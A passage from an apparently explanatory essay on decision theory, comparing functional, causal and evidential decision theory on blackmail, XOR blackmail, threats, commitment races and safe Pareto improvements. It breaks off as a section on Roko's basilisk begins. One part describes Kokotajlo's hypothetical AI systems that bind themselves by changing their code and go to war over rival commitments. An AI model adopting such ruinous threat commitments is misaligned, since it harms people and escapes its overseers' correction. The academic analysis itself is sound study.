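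Under CDT she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. Under EDT she also pays, because once she has read the letter, learning that she had paid would be much better news than learning that she had refused. The blackmailer can work this out, so he runs the program against followers of both theories. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind herself to refuse.

An FDT agent compares the possible outputs of her decision function for the input "I have received the letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees this and runs the program, and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", he foresees that and never runs the program, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and the letter never arrives. As in counterfactual mugging, she gets this result only because she doesn't update on what she sees. If she did, the letter would rule out the world in which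 the program never ran, and she would pay.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the agent judges the act of refusing by looking only at a situation in which she gets no letter and so has nothing to refuse. This is a fair criticism of describing the calculation as a comparison of acts. The calculation makes better sense as a comparison of policies, since a policy can be valuable because it prevents the situation it was meant for, which is how nuclear deterrence is supposed to work.

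### If the blackmailer makes mistakes

A perfect predictor never sends the letter to someone who would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. So an FDT agent refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. She wouldn't want to switch to CDT for the occasion either, because she imagines that an algorithm that gave in at this point would attract more blackmail. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. Refusing would then cost only $110, so they probably meant 0.11%.)

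In their example the blackmailer always targets people who would pay. The following extension, which is not in their paper, lets him err in both directions. Suppose he mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*, and a payer for a refuser with the same probability. The expected losses are

pay: (1 − *e*) × $1,000

refuse: *e* × $1,000,000

Refusing is better only if *e* is below 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%.

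| Blackmailer's error rate | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $999.90 | $100 | Refuse |
| 0.05% | $999.50 | $500 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $999 | $1,000 | Pay, by $1 |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 | Pay |
| 10% | $900 | $100,000 | Pay |

An FDT agent would therefore pay a blackmailer who, like Newcomb's predictor, is right 99% of the time. Human blackmailers are unlikely to be that accurate, so on these figures FDT gives people little reason to refuse.

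The threshold depends on the size of the demand relative to the threatened damage, so FDT protects its followers best against blackmailers who demand a lot. If the blackmailer demands *D* and threatens damage of *H*, refusing is better when *e* is below *D*/(*D* + *H*). In the original version of the problem, which Soares and Fallenstein called counterfactual blackmail, an AI that trades shares receives a demand for $100 million. The blackmailer has planted a computer virus that will crash the market unless the AI pays, costing each of them at least $150 million. If the damage is exactly $150 million, the AI should refuse as long as the blackmailer errs less than 40% of the time. If a blackmailer instead threatens $1,000,000 of damage and demands only $100, an FDT agent will pay unless his error rate is below about 0.01%.

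Refusing offers no protection against a blackmailer who sends the same letter to everybody, because it doesn't make him any less likely to send it. An FDT agent would therefore pay him $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, as anyone else would. She does best to refuse only blackmailers whose decision to threaten her depends closely enough on what she would do. Blackmailers who know this have a reason to seem worse at predicting her than they are.

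The calculation also assumes that the blackmailer acts on his prediction however unreliable it is. But he too loses $1,000,000 each time he wrongly targets a refuser. If half of his possible targets would pay, he profits only when *e* is below 1/1,001, the same threshold as before, because his gains and losses are the same size as theirs. If he is right 99% of the time, he profits only if more than 91% of his possible targets would pay. Suppose, then, that more than 9% of them are FDT agents who reason alike, and that he will give up blackmail if it is unprofitable. If they all refused, he would stop. An FDT agent who took this into account would refuse even at 99% accuracy. This is a much stronger defence than she has alone, but it relies on the others sharing her reasoning and on the blackmailer knowing that they do.

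### A letter about termites

FDT and CDT both recommend refusing in a problem called XOR blackmail, while EDT recommends paying. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a certain letter, and sends it only if exactly one of two things is true:

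- she has no termites and will pay, or
- she has termites and won't pay.

The letter explains all this, and she receives it. Suppose for simplicity that his predictions are never wrong.

Under EDT she reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, and if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying would be far better news, so she pays. But whether the house had termites was settled before anybody wrote to her. To see what her policy achieves, let *p* be the probability that she has them.

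| Policy | Termites (probability *p*) | No termites (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Agents with a policy of paying lose, on average, (1 − *p*) × $1,000 more than agents with a policy of refusing. Their policy doesn't prevent any infestations and only changes which houses get the letter.

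The waste is easier to see in the original version, which Soares and Fallenstein called evidential blackmail. A share-trading AI assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, so its expected loss is $600,000. Someone with inside knowledge sends it a letter like the one about termites and asks for $100 million. An AI that follows EDT pays. Before the letter arrives, this policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.996 × $100 million, or $99.6 million, and does nothing to reduce the risk of a scandal.

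CDT and FDT agents refuse for different reasons. If an agent with termites receives the letter and refuses to pay, the theories disagree about what would have happened had she paid. Under CDT, she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. This implies that the predictor, who is never wrong, would have been wrong. Under FDT, the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter, but she would still have had termites.

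Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, objects to calling this blackmail, and he is right by the no-interaction baseline. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything. He can make money by checking which houses are clean and writing to the EDT agents who own them. If he also writes to people who won't pay, perhaps to build credibility, they get a valuable warning about their termites for free.

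### What defenders of EDT can say

Defenders of EDT have an established answer to the smoking lesion, Ellery Eells's tickle defence. An agent who notices her craving for a cigarette already has the evidence that smoking would give her, so she may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help with the termites. The homeowner knows the letter is true, and it connects the termites with what she does, not with what she feels like doing. She pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows she is going to pay.

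The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work on FDT, made the same point in *New paper* (2017), its announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MIRI wrote that XOR blackmail isolates the fault in EDT more precisely than earlier problems did, because the modifications that rescue EDT elsewhere don't work here. Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception, an agent who is completely certain that she won't pay. EDT can't assign a value to an act with probability zero, so she never considers paying. But somebody would first have to work out the right answer for her and convince her that she would choose it.

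Comparing results among people who open the letter does not justify paying, because the predictor selects payers and refusers differently. He writes to payers only if their houses are clean and to refusers only if theirs are infested, so the payers who open the letter lose $1,000 and the refusers lose $1,000,000. A defender of paying might cite this difference, much as some argue that one-boxers are right because they end up rich. Across all homeowners, however, termites are equally common among payers and refusers, and the payers are poorer on average.

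Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, offers a defence based on the agent's uncertainty about whether she is being simulated. If the predictor simulates the agent to find out what she will do, she can't be sure whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she could tell, the simulation would be no use to the predictor. Treutlein argues that this uncertainty makes her reasoning "more updateless", because she has to consider the problem without knowing which of the two she is.

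How much this helps depends on the probabilities and the sums of money involved, as an original calculation illustrates. Suppose the simulated agent always reads the letter, the real agent reads it only if the predictor sends it, and she gives equal weight to every reading that might be hers. In the scandal version, her probability of a scandal is 0.2% if she pays and 0.8% if she refuses. The difference is worth about $900,000, far less than the $100 million the predictor demands, so she now refuses under EDT. But if the homeowner starts with a 50% probability of termites, her probability of having them is 1/3 if she pays and 2/3 if she refuses, so she still pays the $1,000. The possibility of being a simulation weakens the false reassurance she gets from paying but does not remove it.

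Choosing a policy before the letter arrives is a more complete solution, because learning then that she would pay gives the homeowner no evidence about termites. Under updateless EDT, which MacDermott and colleagues suggested as a substitute for FDT, she therefore refuses and saves (1 − *p*) × $1,000. But this defence gives up much of what made EDT attractive, since the homeowner no longer simply prefers whatever would be the best news given everything she knows.

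### Making threats

FDT protects an agent against blackmail because she is willing to accept a loss when a good policy requires it. Critics can object that if she will lose $1,000,000 rather than pay a blackmailer who misjudged her, she should also be willing to carry out her own threat after it has failed, provided that this willingness usually gets her what she demands.

Consider a threatener who demands 1 unit of value. Carrying out the threat would cost him 2 and his target 10. Each of them adopts a policy, and each can predict the other's. (The numbers are an original illustration.)

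| Threatener's policy | Target pays if threatened | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten, and carry it out if she refuses | Threatener +1, target −1 | Threatener −2, target −10 |
| Make no threat | Both 0 | Both 0 |

If he threatens and she pays, neither could do better by changing policy alone. He would forgo a gain of 1 by not threatening, and she would lose 10 instead of 1 by refusing. The same is true if he makes no threat and she would refuse one. He would lose 2 by threatening her, and she would gain nothing by becoming willing to pay. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one with a threat and a payment and one with neither. If she would refuse more than a third of the time, he loses on average by threatening her.

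Once his target has refused, a threatener who follows CDT would lose 2 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A target who understands this can safely refuse, unless the threatener has a reputation to protect or a device, like the blackmailer's program, that leaves him no choice. A threatener who follows FDT may need neither. If his target can predict him, and would pay if she expected him to carry out the threat, his best policy is to carry it out if she refuses. A target who follows CDT then pays, because she would rather lose 1 than 10. FDT therefore seems to favour making threats against people who would give in, at least for an agent with no scruples about it.

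It is much less clear what happens when the target follows FDT too. One approach is to put one party's policy first and have that party choose it knowing how the other will best respond. If the target's policy comes first, she refuses, because the threatener will threaten her only if she would pay, and both get 0. If his policy comes first, he threatens her, because she will then pay, and he gets 1. The outcome depends entirely on whose policy comes first, which the table does not specify.

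FDT as published doesn't settle it either. In mechanical blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer runs his program if and only if he predicts payment, so in effect he responds to a policy the agent already has. They don't ask what the blackmailer should do if he follows FDT himself. Even if both parties chose whole policies, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, each would still need a graph showing how the other's policy depends on its own, and FDT takes that graph as given. Their claim that FDT agents resist extortion is well supported when the extortionist adapts to his victims, but they haven't shown that it holds when the victims might adapt to him.

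### When both sides follow the theory

People who tried to apply TDT to this situation ran into the same difficulty. In one online debate, a participant imagined two TDT agents. One has a cookie worth 1 unit, and the other can send her a letter that says, in effect, "Give me your cookie or I will destroy the universe". If he sends it and she refuses, both suffer an unlimited loss.

The usual argument for refusing is that people rarely blackmail someone who is known never to pay. But a blackmailer can equally argue that people rarely refuse someone who is known never to back down. The participant also claimed that a policy of never paying is itself a kind of blackmail, since it threatens the other agent that both will lose everything if the letter is sent. If TDT recommended that the owner of the cookie stand firm, it would recommend the same to the sender, and the universe would end. TDT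 therefore can't recommend refusing every threat.

Another participant replied that this works only if the two positions are exactly alike, and that with any difference between them, one agent's choice no longer determines the other's and TDT gives no answer. That reply overstates things a little, because dependence can weaken without disappearing. A simpler problem with the original argument is that sending a threat and receiving one are different inputs, and the same function can give different outputs for them. Even exact copies could follow the policy "threaten when you can, and pay when threatened", which never destroys the universe.

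Whether copies would choose that policy is another matter. Suppose two copies play the game with a demand of 1, each is equally likely to be the threatener or the target, and they choose one policy for both roles. Their expected payoffs are as follows:

| Shared policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Threaten, and pay if threatened | ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 |
| Threaten, and refuse if threatened | −½ × 2 − ½ × 10 = −6 |
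| Never threaten | 0 |

Copies should avoid combining threats with refusals, but their other options are equally good, because a payment only moves value from one copy to the other. If the copy making a threat loses even 0.1 by doing so, threatening and paying is worth −0.05 on average, and the copies should not threaten each other.

Some people hope that TDT can be extended so that its followers always make mutually beneficial trades and never make threats, which tend to destroy value. The result for copies gives this hope some support, but it relies on each copy being as likely to make the threat as to receive it. A powerful agent who expects always to be the threatener doesn't have this reason to hold back. The participant who raised this hope knew of no meaningful progress towards such an extension.

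### Is it rational to pay?

Schwarz thinks you should pay a blackmailer even if you would have been better off as someone who refuses. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a single payment of $1 will keep it secret. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen again, so refusing won't deter anyone else. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. FDT's defenders say that a person who would refuse would probably not have received the demand. Schwarz answers that you have already received it, so you can no longer avoid it.

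Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. The example is also weaker evidence against FDT than it seems. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer can misjudge both people who would pay and people who would refuse, FDT recommends refusing only if he is wrong less than about once in a million times. If he is wrong once in a thousand times, an FDT agent pays the $1 as readily as Schwarz would. The theories still disagree about a blackmailer who is almost never wrong, but few people have reliable intuitions about such a person.

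Schwarz considers blackmail one of several situations in which it is better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy knows that Donald has committed an indiscretion. If he refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his indiscretion will also become public, and both will suffer. A rational Donald pays, so Stormy has a reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he would irrationally refuse, she would leave him alone.

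Schwarz would change what Donald cares about rather than his decision theory. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin Stormy along with himself than give in, refusing is the rational choice for him under CDT. Schwarz points out that vengeful CDT agents, like FDT agents, rarely face blackmail. This seems a realistic account of how people resist threats, and it doesn't require anyone to reason about what an algorithm might have returned.

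But vengefulness helps threateners too. Suppose that in the game with a demand of 1, each party gains *v* for every unit the other loses and loses *v* for every unit the other gains. For the target, refusing is then worth −10 + 2 × *v*, and paying is worth −1 − *v*. She refuses only if *v* is above 3, which means caring more than three times as much about hurting him as about her own welfare. For the threatener, carrying out a failed threat is worth −2 + 10 × *v*, which is positive when *v* is above 0.2, so even a little spite makes his threats believable. Pride in not giving in works better for the target, because it makes her more willing to refuse without making his threats more believable.

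### Refusing as a commitment

Reading FDT charitably, as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of which acts are rational, would narrow the disagreement. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts you well, if you can. You can't foresee every such situation, but you could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. From then on you would act much as an FDT agent does, but you would refuse blackmail to honour your earlier commitment, without believing that you control the past or that a stranger shares your algorithm.

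Schwarz could accept most of this. He already agrees that Donald would be better off as someone who refuses, and he could describe the commitment as a sensible plan to behave irrationally later. The remaining question is partly psychological, namely whether people can keep such a commitment when it goes badly, as in the Bomb case, where keeping it means burning to death to save $100.

The commitment also has to make people keep promises without making them carry out failed threats. A hitchhiker who pays his driver is still better off than if he had never promised to, whereas carrying out a failed threat leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. A rule that people should keep only the commitments that have left them better off would therefore separate these two cases, but it would also release the victim of a mistaken blackmailer, who is about to lose $1,000,000 because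 she resolved not to pay $1,000. If she may not give in once her policy has failed, it is hard to see why the threatener may.

The general commitment also doesn't determine what two people should do when both have made it. In the game with a demand of 1, the threatener would have benefited from committing to his threat before the target committed to refusing, and she would have benefited equally from committing first.

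## Learning, revealing and committing first

A commitment to make a threat, or to never give in to one, influences the other party only if they know about it. A target who never opens a blackmailer's letter can't give in to its demands, and a blackmailer who hasn't heard that a target always refuses may threaten her anyway. An agent can therefore sometimes do better by knowing less, or by letting others know less about her.

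### When information does harm

In economic theory, a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off, but an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents never expect information to hurt them. They offer no theorem, but describe this as a side effect of FDT agents "always acting as they would have precommitted to act". Their reasoning seems to be that an agent can always ignore what she learns. If her best plan without the information is to do X, she can still follow the policy "do X whatever I learn", so her best policy with the information is at least as good.

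One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). In a version from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), a predictor moves first, making his best reply to what he expects Alice to do. Alice sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if only she dares, −1 if only he dares, and −10 if they both dare and crash.

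If Alice follows EDT and sees that her opponent has dared, she swerves, because −1 is better than −10. He foresees this, so he dares. She would do better blindfolded. Daring would then be good evidence that he had swerved, so she would dare and get 0. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1 unit of payoff for the blindfold. If she follows FDT, she dares whatever she sees. He foresees that too, so he swerves, and she gets 0 without a blindfold.

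This defence works because the predictor responds to Alice's policy, but it fails against people who respond to what she knows. Suppose a software company hires only programmers who have never read a rival's source code, because it can't tell who would copy it. A programmer who reads the code saves work worth 5 but loses a job worth 20, so she is 15 worse off even if her policy is never to copy a line. An FDT agent would leave the code unread, which means she assigns a negative value to the information.

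Yudkowsky allows for something like this in a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), where he writes that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant unless some "perverse" agent punishes her for learning. He adds that the punisher should lose by doing so. But the company isn't perverse and doesn't lose, since its rule protects it from lawsuits. The claim about FDT is therefore too strong unless limited to cases where others respond only to what the agent would do with the information. Yudkowsky and Soares do say they would plausibly endorse self-blinding if it were important for getting good results.

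Choosing to observe less can also take the place of a commitment. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies simple games in which a sender sends a message and a receiver responds with one of two actions. It proves that a receiver who can choose in advance how much to observe can do as well as one who has committed to a response to every message. A manager who would give in to any good excuse, for example, may get more punctual staff by refusing to hear excuses.

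### Reading the twin's choice

Learning what another agent has done can also remove the reason to cooperate with her. Suppose that the twin in an original variation on the twin prisoner's dilemma chooses first and seals her choice in an envelope. She knows whether the agent will open it before making a choice.

If the envelope stays sealed, an EDT agent cooperates, as in the original problem. If she opens it, her choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so *d* falls from 1 to 0. Whatever she finds, she then gets $1,000 more by defecting, so she defects. Her twin can foresee this and defects as well.

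| Theory that both twins follow | Each gets, envelope sealed | Each gets, envelope opened |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

An EDT agent would pay up to $999,000 beforehand to keep the envelope sealed. If she opened it secretly, her twin would still cooperate only if the twin didn't foresee it. If *f* is the probability that the twin does foresee it, opening the envelope is worth $1,001,000 − *f* × $1,000,000. This is more than the $1,000,000 she gets by leaving it sealed only if *f* is below one in a thousand, which is unlikely because her twin thinks exactly as she does.

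An FDT agent opens the envelope and does whatever her twin did. Her twin foresees this and cooperates. The agent then gives up $1,000 even though she can see that her twin has cooperated, just as she does when she sees a million dollars in a transparent box. An agent who uses logical counterfactuals but updates on what she sees would defect and end up with $1,000, like the EDT agent.

She could also learn the other party's choice by calculating it. This is a problem if her partner is a simpler agent whose reasoning she can follow to the end, because once she knows what he does, she can learn nothing more about it from her own choice. The problem doesn't arise with an exact twin, since she can't finish predicting her twin before she has finished deciding. To keep the benefits of cooperating with the simpler agent, she has to judge her policies by what she knew before the calculation, as she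 did with the digit of pi in counterfactual mugging. FDT's published rule doesn't cover how her probabilities and her graph should change while she thinks, so it doesn't specify how to do this.

### Showing evidence on conditions

People often keep information to themselves because the other side would use it against them, but this can cost both sides money. Suppose an inventor claims that a company copied her design, and $100,000 is at stake. She would win in court 80% of the time if her evidence is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak. A trial would cost each side $10,000. The company thinks her evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak, and makes her one settlement offer.

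With strong evidence she expects $70,000 from a trial after costs, so she will refuse anything less. With weak evidence she will accept $10,000. If the company offers $70,000, it always pays $70,000. If it offers $10,000, she accepts half the time, and otherwise they go to a trial that costs the company $90,000 on average, so its average cost is $50,000. The company therefore makes the low offer, and half of these disputes end in a trial that wastes $20,000.

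The inventor could avoid the trial by showing strong evidence, but she has no reason to, because the company would then offer her $70,000, which is what she expects from the trial anyway. If seeing the evidence also helped the company's lawyers cut her chance of winning to 50%, the company would offer only $40,000.

A conditional commitment solves this problem. The company promises to pay $80,000 to an inventor who shows it strong evidence, and she shows the evidence only because of that promise. She gets $80,000 instead of $70,000, and the company pays $80,000 instead of $90,000. An inventor with weak evidence still gets $10,000. This works only if nobody can fake the evidence and the company can't break its promise. A contract could make the promise binding, as could programs that read each other's code.

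Being able to show evidence can leave people worse off, because others draw conclusions from silence. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that an inventor's evidence is strong. If inventors can't show their evidence, the company offers everyone $70,000. If they can show it, and those with strong evidence do, the company concludes that the others have weak evidence and offers them $10,000. An inventor's expected payment across both kinds of evidence falls from $70,000 to $58,000.

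*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a broad class of games like this, in which the other party would leave the sender with the least she would accept if he knew everything. It finds that, under standard technical assumptions, she can get virtually the same range of payoffs by deciding later what to show as by committing to a disclosure rule in advance. But these games can have several equilibria, and in some she is worse off than if she could not disclose her evidence.

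### The race to commit

In ordinary Chicken, neither driver is a predictor, and a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees her do it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this gives agents a dangerous reason to commit as early as possible.

His argument concerns agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. Such a person might refuse to hand over her lunch money because doing so would encourage more bullying, but still give in when the stakes are high enough. Whoever commits first against an agent like this can largely decide the outcome.

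An agent commits first if she commits before learning about the other agent's commitment, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. She may learn about it by observing the other agent or by working out what such an agent would do. Thinking can therefore put her at a disadvantage, because she may discover a commitment that she then feels bound to accept. This gives her a reason to commit before thinking further.

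The other agent has the same reason, and if each commits without knowing about the other, they crash. To put rough numbers on this, use Alice's payoffs for both drivers, and suppose that two drivers who haven't committed toss a coin to decide who swerves, so that each expects −0.5. Let *p* be a driver's probability that the other has already committed to daring. Her expected payoffs are

commit: −10 × *p*

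wait: −1 × *p* − 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

Committing is better when *p* is below 1/19, or about 5%. If both drivers think there is only a 1% chance that the other has committed, both commit and both get −10. Exact copies who know they are copies can avoid this by treating their choices as linked, since both committing is much worse than both waiting. The risk is greatest between agents who reason differently and underestimate the chance that the other has committed.

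Commitments made with good intentions may still lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but disagree about what counts as bullying. For one, it means demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give you. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most they could get. When the two systems meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war.

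These rules can differ by a lot. Suppose each party could get at most 10. The first can have 5 at no cost to the second, but every unit beyond that costs the second 2. Nash's solution maximises the product of the gains, so it gives them 5 and 10. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them about 6.7 each. If each party insists on the rule that favours it, they demand 6.7 and 10, which they can't both have. (The numbers are not Kokotajlo's.)

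One objection is that any intelligent agent would foresee this and make a more sensible commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead agents to commit before they have thought of a better option. Another objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people. He answers that an AI could bind itself by changing its code, and might be more credible and harder to retaliate against than a person. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

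His argument depends on agents being as responsive as he assumes. If an agent is known to be too proud to yield, others have less reason to race to commit first, although she may crash more often.

### Does updatelessness help?

An updateless agent is not immune to this pressure. She chooses her policy without letting the other side's commitments influence her, which is how Alice beats a predictor. But two agents who both do this may both dare, since each wants the other to adapt to her. Kokotajlo says that going updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it gives agents another reason to hurry. When he first learned about the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

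Soto argues that every agent faces a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on some piece of information can respond well to it, but others may be able to exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information prevents them from exploiting the agent in this way, but the agent may then do something foolish that the information would have prevented. Which is better depends on what the agent believed before it learned anything, and agents that started with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

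Yudkowsky objected that learning a fact can't harm an updateless agent, because she reacts to it as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the problem is how to decide which facts one's actions should depend on. Soto's reply seems right. A driver may know that her opponent has thrown away his steering wheel and still crash into him, because the policy that looked best beforehand was never to swerve.

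Soto also doubts that more intelligent agents would find bargaining easy. Improving a Go program makes it better at beating humans, but not at beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents may find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a larger share.

In the discussion of Soto's post, one commenter suggested a compromise: update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent who did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking. She would still pay after an ordinary coin landed tails, but not after working out an unfavourable digit of pi. The commenter accepted that this would sometimes leave her worse off. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might not follow the same rule. If they commit before thinking, an agent who thinks first will still have to give way. The compromise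 therefore gives her a sensible way to behave, but it doesn't end the race to commit first unless enough others adopt it.

### Changing a policy after a new idea

An agent who commits early may not have considered every possibility. Macé and colleagues distinguish being unsure whether something is true from never having thought of it. In their game of Chicken, the predictor might be "crazy", meaning he dares whatever Alice's policy is. If she gives this probability *c* and her policy is always to dare, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so she expects −10 × *c*. If her policy is to swerve when she sees her opponent dare, both kinds of predictor dare and she gets −1. Swerving is better when *c* is above 0.1.

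Suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors, so she has settled on always daring. Then she sees her opponent dare, and the possibility occurs to her. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the idea and keeps daring. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If that probability is one half, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves. She is still updateless, because she treats her opponent's move as a reminder of something she had overlooked rather than as evidence that he is crazy.

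The drawback is that a normal predictor can exploit her. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. Macé and colleagues therefore consider another kind of open-minded agent, who revises her policy only when doing so wouldn't let anyone exploit her in this way. Alice's payoffs are as follows:

| Alice's approach | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
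|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded, with *c* revised to above 0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded only when nobody can exploit it | 0 | −10 |

They show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that looks best on her revised beliefs and be safe from exploitation. They prefer the first, which seems reasonable because Alice loses 1 to a predictor who manipulates her but avoids losing 10 to one she hadn't thought of. She still has to choose the revised probability, though. An agent who thinks she should have put *c* at 0.05 will behave quite differently after the same surprise from one who thinks she should have put it at 0.5.

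Soto thinks open-mindedness helps agents find better partial commitments but doesn't remove the underlying trade-off. One commenter defended open-mindedness by arguing that if an agent knows a specific reason why staying open-minded would harm her, the theory itself can recommend that she stop. If she knows of no such reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that there is one.

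### Making the crash less costly

Two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will agree to it if each expects to win without the coin. The owners of programs that read each other's code may disagree in the same way about which deal to choose.

Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022, avoid this disagreement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the players would have played the original game, so they don't have to agree about who would have won.

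Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, "concede", which always gives her less than swerving does. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff:

| First driver | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
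| Swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Instead of driving, each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have already bound themselves to act on the results and to make payments to each other. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for example, the second concedes and the first pays her 3 out of his 8, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they both really dare or both swerve, with a 5/12 chance of a crash. The game on paper has these payoffs:

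| First driver writes | Second writes "dare" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| "Swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Nobody gets less than in the corresponding outcome of the original game, and the loss when both dare falls from 9 to 2. This shouldn't make the drivers more reckless, because the reward for winning has shrunk in proportion. In either game, daring is worthwhile only if the chance that the other dares is below 1/6. The drivers can therefore keep disagreeing about who will back down, and both should still prefer the game on paper.

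This assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, so they ignore "concede" in the original game. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is plausible for ideal agents but less so for people, who may care about the size of a loss as well as the odds.

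The paper's first theorem says when such an improvement exists for two players who can't pay each other but can commit to destroying some of their own gains. To apply it, first remove the options that players would never choose. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A safe improvement that keeps the structure of the game exists if and only if one of two conditions holds:

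- none of the remaining outcomes is Pareto optimal in the full game, or
- exactly one remaining pair of payoffs is Pareto optimal, it gives at least one player the most she can get in the remaining game, and that player could also get some other payoff there.

The reason is that a safe improvement must leave a Pareto optimal outcome unchanged and must rescale each player's payoffs by a fixed rule, such as "half plus 2.5". If two different outcomes must stay unchanged, the only possible rule is one that leaves every payoff as it is.

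By the theorem, the drivers' game without "concede" has no such improvement, because the payoffs 5 and 1, 1 and 5, and 3 and 3 are all Pareto optimal. Letting the drivers pay each other doesn't help, because each pair already adds up to the highest possible total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose instead that the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write down. Safe improvements then exist in essentially every game where the players' total payoff isn't constant, as in Chicken. In the paper's tests on randomly generated games, the new methods produced safe improvements much more often than earlier ones, especially when players could pay each other.

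Other recent work varies the commitments that players need. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) keeps essentially the assumptions of the 2022 work and uses commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies how to infer safe improvements without first predicting which equilibrium players will reach. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), each player can submit a program that "renegotiates". If the players' default programs would produce a wasteful outcome, such as a crash, two renegotiating programs replace it with one that is at least as good for everybody.

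This could make a commitment race much less dangerous, since each agent could keep her aggressive default and still avoid the worst result. But the players must choose among different safe improvements. In the game with "concede", one set of payments would add 2 to the first driver's payoff in every outcome and leave the second driver's unchanged, while another would do the reverse. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit early to the version that favours her. If they can't agree, they play the original game, where each loses 9 in a crash. Distant traders like Anna and Ben, who can't sign a joint commitment, would also have to choose the same improvement independently.

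## Roko's basilisk and the claim that publishing an idea endangers readers

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future AI may torture people who knew it might exist but did too little to help create it. People who had never thought of such an AI would be safe, so anyone who publishes the argument would endanger readers. Readers would be like a driver in a commitment race, who can lose by learning what her opponent has committed to, except that their opponent doesn't exist yet. The name dates from early 2011 and alludes to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which a picture kills people who look at it.

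### What happened on LessWrong

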